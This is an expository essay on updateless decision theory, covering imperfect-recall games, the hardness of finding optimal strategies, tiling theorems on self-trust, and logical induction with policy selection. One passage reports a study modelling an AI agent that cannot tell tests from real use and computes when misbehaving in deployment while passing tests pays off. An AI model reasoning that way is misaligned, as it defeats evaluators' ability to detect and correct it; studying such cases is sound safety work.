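The driver still values his plan at 4/3 before setting out and at 1.6 at a junction. The figure rises because averaging over junctions gives extra weight to trips that reach the second one. *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a companion paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry, concerns the same kind of shift in probabilities. A car leaves the road with probability ½ at each of two junctions, so before the trip the passenger gives probability ½ to reaching the second. If he then finds himself at a junction, can't tell which, and counts junctions as the driver did, he gives 1/3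 to being at the second and 2/3 to being at the first. The probability that the trip reaches the second is now 1/3 + 2/3 × ½ = 2/3, up from ½, even though he knew all along that he would come to a junction. *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, a later philosophical paper, accepts that the driver's evaluations change in this way, but concludes that he has no real reason to give up his plan.

In this game, the driver's reasoning at the junction rules out every plan but one. In a more complicated example, Aumann, Hart and Perry found three plans that it did not rule out, only one of which was the best. They held that a driver who had chosen one of the other two by mistake should keep to it. His situation is like red-red in the button game. They relied on the driver to choose the best plan at the planning stage, and said that a driver who had not planned would have to think hard at the junction.

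In a 2009 LessWrong post, also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai asked why the driver shouldn't simply remember the best plan or compute it again at each junction. One reader thought this was unfair to the economists, arguing that they had never given up the planning answer and were explaining how to reason at a junction if one insists on doing so. Dai replied that one can endorse the plan's answer without endorsing their way of finding it at a junction. His suggestion does seem to leave little hard thinking for a driver who hasn't planned ahead. The formula 4p − 3p² doesn't depend on where the driver is, so he can maximize it as easily at a junction as at home.

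### What equilibrium guarantees

The driver's problem is what game theorists call a single-player game with imperfect recall. Such a game is a tree of decision points, and the player can't tell apart points in the same information set. An information set corresponds to an observation. A world program in Dai's formulation has this structure if it calls the agent's algorithm several times without passing it any information about earlier calls.

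*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) compares three standards for a strategy. The strictest is global optimality. The next is evidential equilibrium, in which the agent can't do better by changing its response to one observation, assuming it makes the same change every time it has that observation. When random responses are allowed, this is local optimality as defined above. The weakest is causal equilibrium, in which the agent can't do better by changing its response on a single occasion, assuming it follows its strategy on every other occasion, even those that look the same.

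The two kinds of equilibrium use different rules for beliefs. Under the causal rule, the driver counts occasions, which is how he arrived at 3/5. Under the evidential rule, he counts complete runs of the game, in this case whole trips, so his calculation at the junction is 4q − 3q² again. This difference helps explain the apparent gain from q = 1/3, which came from counting occasions while treating the choice as if it applied to both junctions.

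Every globally optimal strategy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one. Tewolde and colleagues used a small game to show that neither converse is true. The player has two possible observations. She chooses among L, C and R at the first, which she may have twice, and between X and Y at the second. Choosing L, then R, then X gives a utility of 5, choosing R and then Y gives 1, and every other sequence gives 0. If l, r, x and y are the probabilities of the corresponding actions, her expected utility is 5lrx + ry.

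| Strategy | Expected utility | Highest standard it meets |
|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | Causal equilibrium |
| R, then Y | 1 | Evidential equilibrium |
| L or R at random, then X | 5/4 | Globally optimal |

A player who always chooses C gains nothing by choosing L or R once, because the 5 requires both, but she does gain if she changes her response every time. A player who chooses R and then Y would have to change her responses to both observations to do better.

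The button game shows the same distinction when the agent isn't told which press it is making. Pressing red is then a causal equilibrium, since changing only one press to green earns nothing, but not an evidential one, because switching to green changes both presses. UDT 1.0 also reasons evidentially about occasions that look the same, because they give it the same input.

In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a practical case in which an AI agent can't tell whether it is in a test or in real use. One of their agents gets 10 for misbehaving in real use and 1 for behaving well there, but gets nothing if a test catches it misbehaving. Suppose it faces a test first with probability 4/5 and, if it passes, a second test with probability 4/5. An agent that always misbehaves has an expected payoff of 2. Behaving well on one occasion would lower its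 payoff by 0.2 on average, because it would usually fail the second test anyway. Always misbehaving is therefore a causal equilibrium. But an agent that behaved well half the time, in tests and in use, would have an expected payoff of 2.42.

These games always have an equilibrium, because they have a globally optimal strategy, which is itself an equilibrium. But an equilibrium's payoff can also be far below the best available, and examining any single decision point won't reveal the difference.

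### How hard the best strategy is to find

Always searching for the globally optimal strategy, as UDT 1.1 does, can be computationally hard. In a game of this kind, if the player never forgets, an algorithm can find that strategy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. With imperfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method for it would also yield efficient methods for a huge range of problems that have no known ones. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

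The proof by Tewolde and colleagues turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A is true or B is false or C is true". In the game, chance picks a clause, and the player states a value for each variable in it. She observes only which variable she is asked about, so she must give the same answer whichever clause chance picked. She gets 1 if her answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. An expected utility of 1 is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so finding the best strategy is at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

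A smaller version, with two variables, shows how local choices fail here:

- A is true or B is false
- A is false or B is true
- A is true or B is true

If the player answers "false" for both variables, she satisfies the first two clauses and expects 2/3. Changing either answer alone gains one clause and loses another, but changing both satisfies all three. In this small game she could reach the best strategy by making one change that leaves her expectation unchanged and then the other, but an agent that changes its response only for a definite gain would keep both answers "false".

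The problem remains even if an agent settles for a nearly optimal strategy. Tewolde and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that, with payoffs on a fixed scale, it is still NP-hard to tell whether some strategy reaches a target or every strategy falls short of it by a fixed margin. It is also hard to establish that relying on local optimality is safe, since the 2023 paper shows that deciding whether all evidential equilibria of a game reach a given payoff is NP-hard.

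Causal equilibria are easier to find. Tewolde and colleagues proved that they are exactly the points where expected utility has no upward slope in any direction the agent could adjust its probabilities. An agent can therefore look for one by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting its probabilities in the direction that raises expected utility fastest. This takes time polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the error the agent tolerates. Finding one to very high precision is probably still intractable in general, but for many well-known games the problem can't be NP-hard unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

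These results concern the worst case, and typical problems may be easier. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this on 61 problems, some with millions of decision points. They compared Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees a global optimum if it finishes, with several methods that improve a strategy step by step. One was regret matching, which gives more probability to actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) proves that one version of regret matching always approaches a causal equilibrium.

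Gurobi finished on only about 28% of the problems. In the paper's main comparison it finished on six, and on each the step-by-step methods reached the same optimal value, usually in about a second or less. All six came from two families of problems with a lot of structure: the tests of AI agents and a search for hidden groups in a network. The step-by-step methods did less well on randomly generated games. On three of these, Gurobi ran out of time, but the best strategy it had found still beat the typical result of every step-by-step method. In one, Gurobi had reached the maximum payoff of 1.00, while the step-by-step methods ended between 0.92 and 0.95. In another, it had reached 0.69, while they ended between 0.55 and 0.65.

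The shortfall in those games was moderate, but the paper also constructs games in which it can be as large as one likes. The player has one observation and a single probability x to choose, and her expected utility is

(xᵏ − ε)² / ε

With ε = 0.1, this is 0.1 at x = 0 and 8.1 at x = 1. Between them it first falls to zero and then rises, so a player who starts too low and moves uphill ends at x = 0. About 79% of starting points lead there for k = 10, and about 98% for k = 100. Even with twelve random starts, the number used in the experiments, all of them would end at 0.1 about three times in four when k = 100. If there is only one response to choose, the player can easily avoid this by comparing x = 0 directly with x = 1. With many interacting observations, the corresponding comparison requires the search over whole strategies that she was trying to avoid.

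## Whether an agent can trust decisions it has not yet computed

An agent that can't search through all its strategies has to act without knowing what its other instances will do, though sometimes it could interfere with them. In the button game, suppose the first instance can rig its own hand so that the second press will be green whatever the second instance decides. If it would rather do this than let the second instance decide, it doesn't trust its own way of making decisions.

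In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues define one instance of an agent as trusting another if, given a list of possible modifications and the chance to make them, it wouldn't prefer to modify the other. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier instances trust later ones even though modifications on the list could remove those properties. A decision theory that tiles never gives an agent a reason to stop following it. Demski noted in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) that this requirement rules out most existing decision theories. Causal decision theory fails it because a causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem will want to change how it decides.

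There is some reason to expect UDT to do better, since an updateless agent shouldn't need to bind itself. For example, a causal or evidential agent may want to threaten costly retaliation, but if the threat fails, it will see no point in carrying it out. Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem confirming that UDT does better, and set out to prove some. They describe their results as preliminary mathematical sketches.

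Earlier work on tiling, by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff in 2013, dealt with agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem limits such agents because it implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent that relies on the system therefore can't establish that a successor using the same system will act only on truths. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the same year that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove a tiling result. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a forum post, sketched one for agents that maximize expected utility. It described the probabilistic setting as far less explored than the logical one and warned that the proof might have serious problems. Demski eventually lost interest in the logical approach because he thought that probabilistic results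 could be strong enough and required solutions that looked less suspicious.

### Self-modification and the effective strategy

In the model of Demski and colleagues, some of an agent's actions are self-modifying, meaning that each one forces particular responses to particular other observations. Each also has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. In their example, a robot can alter its circuits with a soldering iron, or it can pretend to solder so well that no observer could tell the difference.

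A strategy s that contains self-modifying actions can be rewritten without them. The procedure replaces one such action with its twin, writes the responses the action would have forced directly into the strategy, and repeats until no self-modifying actions remain. The result is the effective strategy, eff(s), which produces the same outward behaviour as s.

Suppose the first instance in the button game presses green and rigs the second press to be green, although the strategy assigns red to the second press. The effective strategy is then to press green twice.

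Demski and colleagues have to assume that this rewriting always ends and that its result doesn't depend on the order of the steps. This excludes, for example, two instances that each overwrite the other. The formalism doesn't represent time explicitly, so whoever describes a decision problem must ensure that no action modifies a response the agent has already given. Every modification in the formalism is also certain to succeed.

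### Theorem 1

A tiling theorem needs some assumption about the environment, because otherwise the environment could simply punish agents that keep their decision theory. Yudkowsky had called a decision problem fair if an agent's success depends on what it chooses and not on how it thinks. It is fair to punish agents for walking east, since they can walk another way, but unfair to punish them for being written in C++. Demski and colleagues turn this idea into an assumption called Policy Fairness:

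if eff(s) = eff(s′), then EU(s) = EU(s′)

Omega's game in counterfactual mugging can satisfy this, since Omega cares only whether the agent would pay.

Theorem 1 states that, under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying strategy. To prove this, let s be any strategy with self-modifying actions, and let e = eff(s) be its effective strategy. Since e contains no self-modifying actions, rewriting leaves it unchanged, so eff(e) = e = eff(s). By Policy Fairness, s and e therefore have the same expected utility. UDT 1.1 considers every strategy, including e, so for every self-modifying strategy it also considers one without self-modification that is just as good.

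The word "strictly" matters because s and e are tied. If the agent's tie-breaking rule lists self-modifying strategies first, the agent may well modify itself, though its outward behaviour will be the same. Policy Fairness also leaves out practical considerations that would matter to a real agent. Soldering takes time, which is a reason not to do it, but fixing a response now saves working it out later.

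Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying for a different reason. A single maximization settles every response, so there is no second decision for the agent to trust when making the first. Running the maximization again at each decision doesn't help, because the agent still does no significant reasoning about its other instances. They also think it infeasible to build a powerful agent this way, because a realistic agent has to do some new work when it meets a new situation.

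They therefore adopt what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A tiling result should allow for the possibility that the trusting instance can't predict what the other will do, so its trust has to rest on more abstract knowledge, such as which rule the other follows. This excludes some otherwise attractive models. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein had worked out how an agent could reason about itself using a "reflective oracle", which predicts the output of any computation, including the agent's own. Demski objects in *Seeking Collaborators* that it's easy to trust someone if you can anticipate everything they will do.

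### Theorem 2

UDT 1.0 fits the Vingean principle better, since each instance chooses one response while uncertain about the rest. But UDT 1.0 can't tile in every problem. The table lists the first instance's options in the button game, assuming that the instance treats the presses as independent and can rig the second press to be green.

| Chance that the second press is red | Press red | Press green | Press green and rig the second press |
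|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| 1% | $0.05 | $9.90 | $10 |
| 10% | $0.50 | $9 | $10 |
| 70% | $3.50 | $3 | $10 |

In the bottom row, the agent would fall into the trap if it couldn't rig anything. In the two middle rows, it would press green anyway, but any doubt about the second instance is enough to make it strictly prefer rigging the second press.

Theorem 2 therefore needs a further assumption, Policy Coordination. Let s* be the strategy the agent actually follows. Policy Coordination says that if another strategy s is at least as good as s* overall, then each response in s, judged by itself, is at least as good as the corresponding response in s*. Demski and colleagues introduce it to exclude agents stuck in a locally optimal strategy when a better one exists. As the table shows, it also excludes agents that are merely unsure of themselves. With a 10% chance of red, the agent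 presses green and rigs the second press. The effective strategy, green twice, is just as good overall, but pressing green without rigging is worth only $9 when judged by itself.

Under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did, after some observation o. Then s* would contain that action. By Policy Fairness, eff(s*) is as good as s* overall, so by Policy Coordination the response to o in eff(s*) is at least as good as the self-modifying one. But that response isn't self-modifying, which contradicts the supposition.

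Demski and colleagues think too much depends on the coordination assumption. They wanted to show how an agent could come to trust itself by considering how it makes decisions, but here the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its decisions are good.

Such a belief can also be false. Suppose again that each copy in Dai's two-copies game expects the other to do the opposite of whatever it does, but copy 1 now has a third option, to choose A and force copy 2 to choose B. Copy 1 expects $10 from each option, so it has no strict preference for interfering. Both assumptions of Theorem 2 hold, yet the copies can still both choose A and get nothing. The theorem guarantees that an agent is content with its own decision procedure, but that procedure can fail.

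### Theorem 3

For their third theorem, Demski and colleagues replace Policy Coordination with assumptions that make the agent reason about its own rule. They credit the approach to work by Linda Linsefors and Alex Mennen during an internship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Let o be the observation the agent is responding to and o′ the one whose response it could modify. There are five assumptions:

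- **Limited Self-Modification.** A self-modifying action changes exactly one response, to a different observation, and the response it forces isn't itself self-modifying.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A self-modifying action is worth exactly as much as its harmless twin would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Consider the best pair of responses to o and o′. If the agent supposes only that its response to o′ will be the one from the best pair, without knowing which response that is, it expects at least as much as the best pair is actually worth.
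- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the response to o′ that looks best by itself is also the one in the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it responds to each observation as UDT 1.0 prescribes, though it may not know what UDT 1.0 prescribes.

In the third and fourth assumptions, the proof uses pairs whose response to o is not self-modifying. Now let m be a self-modifying action available after o, m̂ its harmless twin, and b the response to o′ that m forces. The proof compares m with the best that the agent can do after o without modifying itself:

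1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, m is worth the same as the pair (m̂, b).
2. That pair is worth no more than the best pair, since m̂ is one of the responses without self-modification and b is one of the possible responses to o′.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than what the agent can expect if it responds well to o and supposes that its response to o′ will be "the one in the best pair, whichever that is".
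4. By Action Coordination, the agent can replace this supposition with "the one that looks best by itself, whichever that is".
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain of this, so supposing it adds nothing. What remains is the expected utility of the best response to o that isn't self-modifying.

So m is worth no more than that response. In the button game, the first instance therefore expects the full $10 from pressing green and leaving the second press to the second instance. It reasons that the second instance follows UDT 1.0 and that UDT 1.0 will choose well, without looking up the second press in a table. If the first instance suspects that the second will be pessimistic and press red, Action Coordination fails and the argument stops at step 4.

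An appendix to the paper contains an earlier version, Theorem 4, with a stronger coordination assumption, which requires the agent to be certain that learning its response to one observation wouldn't change which response to another is best. The button game can't satisfy that assumption, because the best second press is the same color as the first. The version in the main text allows one response to affect which other response is best, as long as the agent is certain that the separate choices will be right.

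### Knowing how good a choice will be

Demski and colleagues regard Faith in Joint Argmax as a weak point. To satisfy it, the agent must know or overestimate the value of the best option before finding out which option it is. Knowing that the best option is the best isn't enough. They compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

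The assumption can fail. Suppose the best move in a later position gives a player a 70% chance of winning. She hasn't found the move yet, and expects that whatever she ends up playing will give her 60%. Someone now offers to force the 70% move on her later self. If she correctly values the offer at 70%, she'll prefer it to leaving the choice open, even though she would have found the same move on her own.

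A sensible person would then notice that her later self can do at least as well as the forced move, and raise her estimate from 60% to 70%. UDT 1.0 doesn't obviously allow this. It evaluates each action by a fixed prior, and the rule has no step for using the result of one evaluation in the next. An overconfident player who expects 90% from whatever she ends up playing easily satisfies the assumption.

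The proof also requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own expectations, since it has to estimate the value of doing whatever has the highest estimated value. Christiano and others had proposed a framework that lets probabilities refer to themselves without contradiction. Demski and colleagues say that using it would improve the result, but no real agent could carry out the computation.

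They call the restrictions on self-modification severe but expect that others can relax them considerably. Some limits would probably remain for an agent that learns from experience, because it can never finish observing the consequences of a modification that changes it forever.

### Doing without a central computation

Nesov claimed that an agent's instances coordinate through their common algorithm, without anyone computing the whole strategy. Theorem 3 describes a case where this works. Each instance compares only its own actions, and it relies on the others without a list of what they will do, because it knows the rule they follow.

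Dai's counterexample had cast doubt on whether choices that each look best separately are also best together. Action Coordination assumes that they are, at least for each pair of observations. The theorem therefore shows that if local decisions coordinate themselves, and the agent is certain that they do, no instance has a reason to take over another's decision. It can't support the claim that local decisions do coordinate themselves.

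Even then the agent may be following a poor strategy, because the assumptions concern only two observations at a time. Consider a button game with three presses, which pays $10 for three greens, $5 for three reds and nothing otherwise. The agent treats the presses as independent and is certain that each will be red. If the third press is red, the best choice for the other two is red for both, whichever two they are. Red is also the best choice for each press individually, so Action Coordination holds, and the other four assumptions can hold too. Forcing one other press to be green would earn nothing, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. It collects $5, while UDT 1.1 would choose three greens and collect $10.

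An agent that could rig both of the other presses at once would do so and get the $10, but Limited Self-Modification forbids that. By rigging them, one instance would in effect choose the whole strategy for all three, acting from its own situation without first conferring with the others. An agent that starts with UDT 1.0 can therefore have a local reason to choose centrally, and the theorems avoid this outcome partly by limiting how much one instance can control.

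### Communication and uncertain modifications

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), began with a suggestion from Garrabrant. According to Demski's writing notes for the paper (2025), Garrabrant heard him talk about his latest tiling work at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University and thought that "communication" between UDT instances could improve the theorems. Demski's first informal sketch of a proof was wrong, and he discarded several drafts of a formal version.

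*Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) calls the finished paper an incremental improvement on *Understanding Trust*, which treated self-modifying actions as a separate class with known effects that always occur. In the new paper, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is closer to the position of a physical agent such as a robot, which can damage its circuits by walking into a wall as well as by soldering them, and can rarely be sure beforehand which actions will do so.

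Demski has since turned to agents that do update. MATS's profile *Abram Demski*, written for applicants to a research mentoring programme, describes a project on when one learning process should trust another. One process represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents the progress of AI.

### An attempt to relax Faith in Joint Argmax

*Tiling Without Omniscience: Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) tries to remove the requirement that the agent know the value of its future choices. It is an unreviewed paper on a personal website that gives no author's name, so its longer proofs need more caution than its simpler observations.

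The proof of Theorem 3 uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, and no later step magnifies an error made there. So if the agent underestimates the value of its future choice by at most ε, it prefers a self-modifying action by at most ε. The chess player underestimated the value of her future choice by ten percentage points, so by her own estimate she would gain at most ten points from having a move forced on her.

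The rest of the paper concerns an agent that repeatedly faces the same choices and learns what they are worth. Its author argues that the agent's errors, including errors about Action Coordination and about its own procedure, average out to zero in the long run. An average of zero still allows occasional large errors. If the agent misjudged its future choices only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, and the proportion would keep falling. But even one mistake could do lasting harm if it led to a modification that the agent can't undo.

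*Tiling Without Omniscience* also needs other assumptions in place of the one it relaxes, and offers three alternatives:

| What the agent or its situation must satisfy | What follows, according to the paper |
|---|---|
| The two responses are probabilistically independent, and one response to o is best whatever the response to o′ | Preference for self-modification averages out to zero |
| The response the agent actually gives to o is best whatever the response to o′ | The same, but the agent may miss the best strategy |
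| The agent commits itself to trying every pair of responses again and again, though ever more rarely | The same, and the agent approaches the best average payoff |

The first alternative sets aside the logical dependence between instances, which UDT 1.0 was supposed to use for coordination. Neither of the first two covers the button game, because green is the best response to green and red is the best response to red. All three keep the limits on self-modification. They also rely on conditions for coherent beliefs about mathematics that Demski and colleagues had only conjectured to be sufficient.

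The third alternative can deal with the button game. An agent that keeps trying every combination will eventually press green twice and find that this pays $10, however pessimistic it was at first. To try a combination deliberately, though, its instances have to follow a common schedule, which the author describes as the agent making an agreement with itself. The instances need no separate step to reach this agreement, because each can compute the schedule on its own, like the tie-breaking rule that the copies share in Dai's game. Still, the schedule is part of the strategy, and no instance arrived at it by choosing its own best response. The method also requires many rounds in which each combination keeps the same average payoff. The author concedes that an agent with a single decision to make can't use it, and Nesov's agent meets Omega only once.

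## Uncertainty about mathematics and the choice of a starting point

Under UDT 1.1, any instance can find the best strategy by leaving its own input out of the calculation, so no instance needs a special vantage point. This works as long as they all use the same estimates of what each strategy leads to. But an agent that can't deduce everything at once revises these estimates as it calculates, and it may rank the strategies differently after an hour than after a minute. Nesov's view then requires a choice of which stage's estimates to use.

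### A player that calculates too much

Dai's prisoner's dilemma, in which the players move in turn, shows how much the stage can matter. The second player can simulate the first, and this leads both to defect. Suppose each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing.

Merely seeing the first player's move does not harm an updateless player, but the second player simulates the first inside its mathematical intuition subroutine, and Dai's procedure has no step for disregarding the result. Once the subroutine has computed the first player's move, the second player treats that move as fixed, whichever response it considers. Defecting then earns it $5 instead of $3 if the first player cooperated, and $1 instead of nothing if the first player defected. The first player expects this and also defects, so each gets $1.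 With less computing power, the second player might have stayed uncertain, and both could have received $3.

A later reader asked how the first player could foresee this if it isn't powerful enough to simulate the second. The reader suggested that the first player could reason in general terms that a player able to simulate it will conclude that the two decisions are independent and will defect regardless.

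Nesov preferred general proofs to simulation. He also argued that if the first player's move depends on the second's, simulating the first player won't produce a definite move, only a rule for how it responds to each move the second might make. Dai answered that the stronger player can keep simulating until the weaker one runs out of time and has to move. Dai also could not simply forbid simulation, because in a game like rock-paper-scissors, working out the opponent's move is clearly right.

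Nesov's suggestion of treating logical uncertainty as part of preference offers a possible solution. The second player would then have no more reason to discard the possibility that the first player's program returns the other move than an agent facing Omega has to discard the tails world. After the simulation, it would still give weight to both possibilities, see that answering cooperation with cooperation is the better strategy, and cooperate.

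The difficulty is where these weights come from. Suppose Omega replaces its coin with the trillionth digit of π. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $1,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each case a weight of ½, so paying has an expected value of $450. With a real coin, the description of the game supplies the weight on tails. Here only one answer is mathematically possible, and the ½ reflects how much the agent had calculated when it assigned the weights.

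Nesov could say that the ½ belongs to the agent's preference anyway. But then the preference includes a particular state of ignorance, and a designer who had looked up the digit first might have given the agent a different preference. The agent would also have to reason sensibly about the digit being odd when it can prove that the digit is even, although anything follows from a contradiction. Dai asked what a general representation of such a preference would look like. Nesov thought that the problem of finding a compact representation didn't hinder the ideas he was exploring.

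### Beliefs that improve with calculation

Some years later, Garrabrant and others proposed logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, an online guide to the method, describes an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time.

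The algorithm works like a market. A share in "the trillionth digit of π is even" pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the algorithm's current probability for the statement. The traders are programs that look for mispriced shares, while a theorem prover gradually establishes which statements are true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If some program always produces outputs within a certain range, a trader that detected this could profit from prices that didn't reflect it, so the prices come to reflect the pattern. If no trader can find a pattern, as seems likely for very late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents.

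Demski and colleagues contrast this with the usual argument for the laws of probability. If your beliefs violate those laws, a bookmaker who knows only what you know can offer you a set of bets that you will accept and that together guarantee you a loss. In mathematics it is hard to say what such a bookmaker knows, because some consequences of your knowledge take far longer to work out than others. Logical induction therefore requires only that beliefs not be easy to exploit, where ease depends on the length of the exploiting program's description and how much computation the program uses.

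This guarantee concerns the long run and allows almost any initial beliefs. In Omega's game with π, paying is worth $1,000 × w − $100 × (1 − w), where w is the weight the agent gives to the digit being odd, so paying is better when w is above 1/11. An agent that happened to start with w at 1/20 would refuse to pay, even though this number would reflect nothing about π or what the agent cares about. Demski and colleagues call the judgements of the initial state "basically arbitrary". It is hard to see why an agent should be bound by what it would have committed to in that state.

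Later beliefs are better, but they may already include the digit. A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs over its present ones, so it won't by itself pick an early stage to follow. One LessWrong commenter described the problem as choosing how much to forget. In pure UDT, the agent judges strategies from maximal ignorance, so it doesn't face this choice. In practice, an agent that knows too little can't compute a good strategy or even write one down. It has to forget less, and by deciding what to forget, it chooses which more ignorant agent to follow.

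### Demski's policy selection

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed making this choice explicit. Let P_n be the beliefs of a logical inductor after n steps. The agent picks a much smaller number of steps, m = f(n), and uses the early beliefs P_m to choose a strategy:

best = argmax_p E_m[U | the strategy is p]

action = best(P_n)

Each candidate p is a program that takes the later beliefs P_n as input and returns an action. So the agent treats what it calculates between step m and step n like an observation, and its early beliefs determine how it responds.

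Two details limit the damage from the early beliefs. The agent occasionally picks a strategy pseudorandomly. Otherwise, if it were offered a choice between 5 and 10 units of utility and believed that taking the 10 would leave it with −10, it would always take the 5 and never discover its mistake. The list of candidate strategies also has to grow slowly. With too many candidates, the one that looks best is often one the agent has overestimated, and the traders need time to correct such errors.

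In the problem with Omega and the digit of π, the agent pays if the digit is too hard for P_m to predict. The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The agent can work out the prediction, and if it treats that prediction as fixed, it takes both boxes. A predictor that expects this leaves the closed box empty. But if the agent chooses its strategy early enough, the predictor can run the same short calculation and see the result, so the best strategy is to take only the closed box. According to a comment on *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, an agent should generally commit to a beneficial strategy early in "logical time", so that even predictors with little computing power can know about it.

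Dai's puzzle has much the same structure. The second player could decide, before simulating the first player, to cooperate if the first player does. If the first player is powerful enough to work out that decision, it has a reason to cooperate, and both get $3.

When the players move simultaneously, the outcome is less clear. Demski thought each player might cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the probability it assigns to the other player cooperating. Two such players would push each other towards full cooperation, but either could then gain by cooperating a little less. He also expected the result to change dramatically if the players used different functions f, and said little was known about this.

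### Too early and too late

Demski called his method a "dirty trick" because it works only if the agent chooses its strategy at the right stage, and the method doesn't specify which stage that is. In his example, an agent that calculates for n steps chooses its strategy after f(n) = log(n) of them. With logarithms to base 2, that is about 30 steps out of a billion. Choosing this early protects the agent from learning things it should have planned for, but its beliefs after 30 steps may be close to worthless. If the function grows faster, the agent has better beliefs when it chooses, but it may already know the digit of π or the predictor's move. Demski sees this as a real trade-off, since the agent has to take crazier possibilities seriously to keep paying when the digit is easier to compute.

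In one of his examples, a creator wants an agent that will plant flowers, gives it an arbitrary utility function, and examines its code. The creator will run the agent only if it would predictably plant them. The agent would prefer not to plant flowers, but it would rather plant them than never exist. It will see a reason to plant them only if it chooses its strategy before it can tell whether it exists. It cannot do this if its starting assumptions already include facts about itself or its senses.

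Troll Bridge is a problem in which, according to Demski, choosing a different stage doesn't help. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying away is worth 5, but a troll destroys the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if the agent crosses during one of its random explorations. The agent can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields 0.
2. The strategy the agent chooses would then avoid the bridge, so the agent would cross only while exploring.
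3. The troll would destroy the bridge, so crossing would indeed yield 0.

This shows that if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that proves this about a claim also proves the claim itself. The agent therefore concludes that crossing yields 0 and doesn't cross, although crossing when it isn't exploring would have yielded 10. Choosing the strategy earlier delays this proof, but as long as f keeps growing, the agent eventually finds it. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Christiano doubted it in the comments.

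Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems like Omega's at the beginning and decide immediately what to do. Demski replied that the agent's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognize such problems. Richard Ngo suggested a further layer, in which the agent uses still earlier beliefs, from step f(f(n)), to decide how to use its beliefs from step f(n). Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about mathematics, answered that they had tried something similar. Extra layers give more protection against harmful information, but the agent makes more silly decisions at the earliest layer, and somebody still has to decide how fast f should grow.

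Policy selection brings back much of what Yudkowsky objected to in 2009, because a particular computation settles the strategy before the agent does most of its thinking. This computation need not have happened in the agent's past. Logical induction is a definite algorithm, so any instance can run it for m steps and get the same result, just as every instance can repeat the same calculation in UDT 1.1. But the instances must also use the same m, and the agent's ranking of histories doesn't determine m, so this amount of computation becomes a new privileged vantage point.

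In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski explained that an outside observer can view a decision problem as a function, substituting different agents and comparing the results. An agent inside the problem can recover something similar by going back to an early state of its beliefs. But it gets a different function for each amount of computing power, and Demski found nothing that marks one of them as correct. He also noted that the agent is locked into the strategy it selects. He would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which strategy to use without coming to reject its own way of deciding, but he did not expect his approach to provide one.

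Nesov can still say that preference determines the best strategy if the agent knows all the consequences of every strategy. But an agent that has calculated that much also knows the digit of π, and the dispute is about whether the odd case should still count. The definition is most useful when the agent is uncertain only about which world is actual. When the uncertainty is mathematical, it seems to me that Nesov needs either to specify weights for mathematical impossibilities or to accept that the standard includes a stage of calculation.

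### Whether the trade-off is avoidable

Soto went further and argued that no fully satisfactory way of implementing updatelessness is in sight. Learning the digit of π may help an agent in many situations it can't foresee. But if its decisions depend on the digit, the agent that finds it even and the one that would have found it odd may act against each other. The same conflict arises for every fact an agent could work out.

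Soto objects that an agent can't solve this by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything it had learned, and the agent would already have lost the benefit of not knowing. If the decision doesn't depend on the new information, the agent is still relying on its earlier beliefs. In his comment on Demski's post, Soto said that an agent whose starting point is too chaotic has simply not updated on enough, while one that knows things it should have ignored has updated on too much. In general, an agent could avoid both problems only if it already knew which information to use or happened to start with the right prior.

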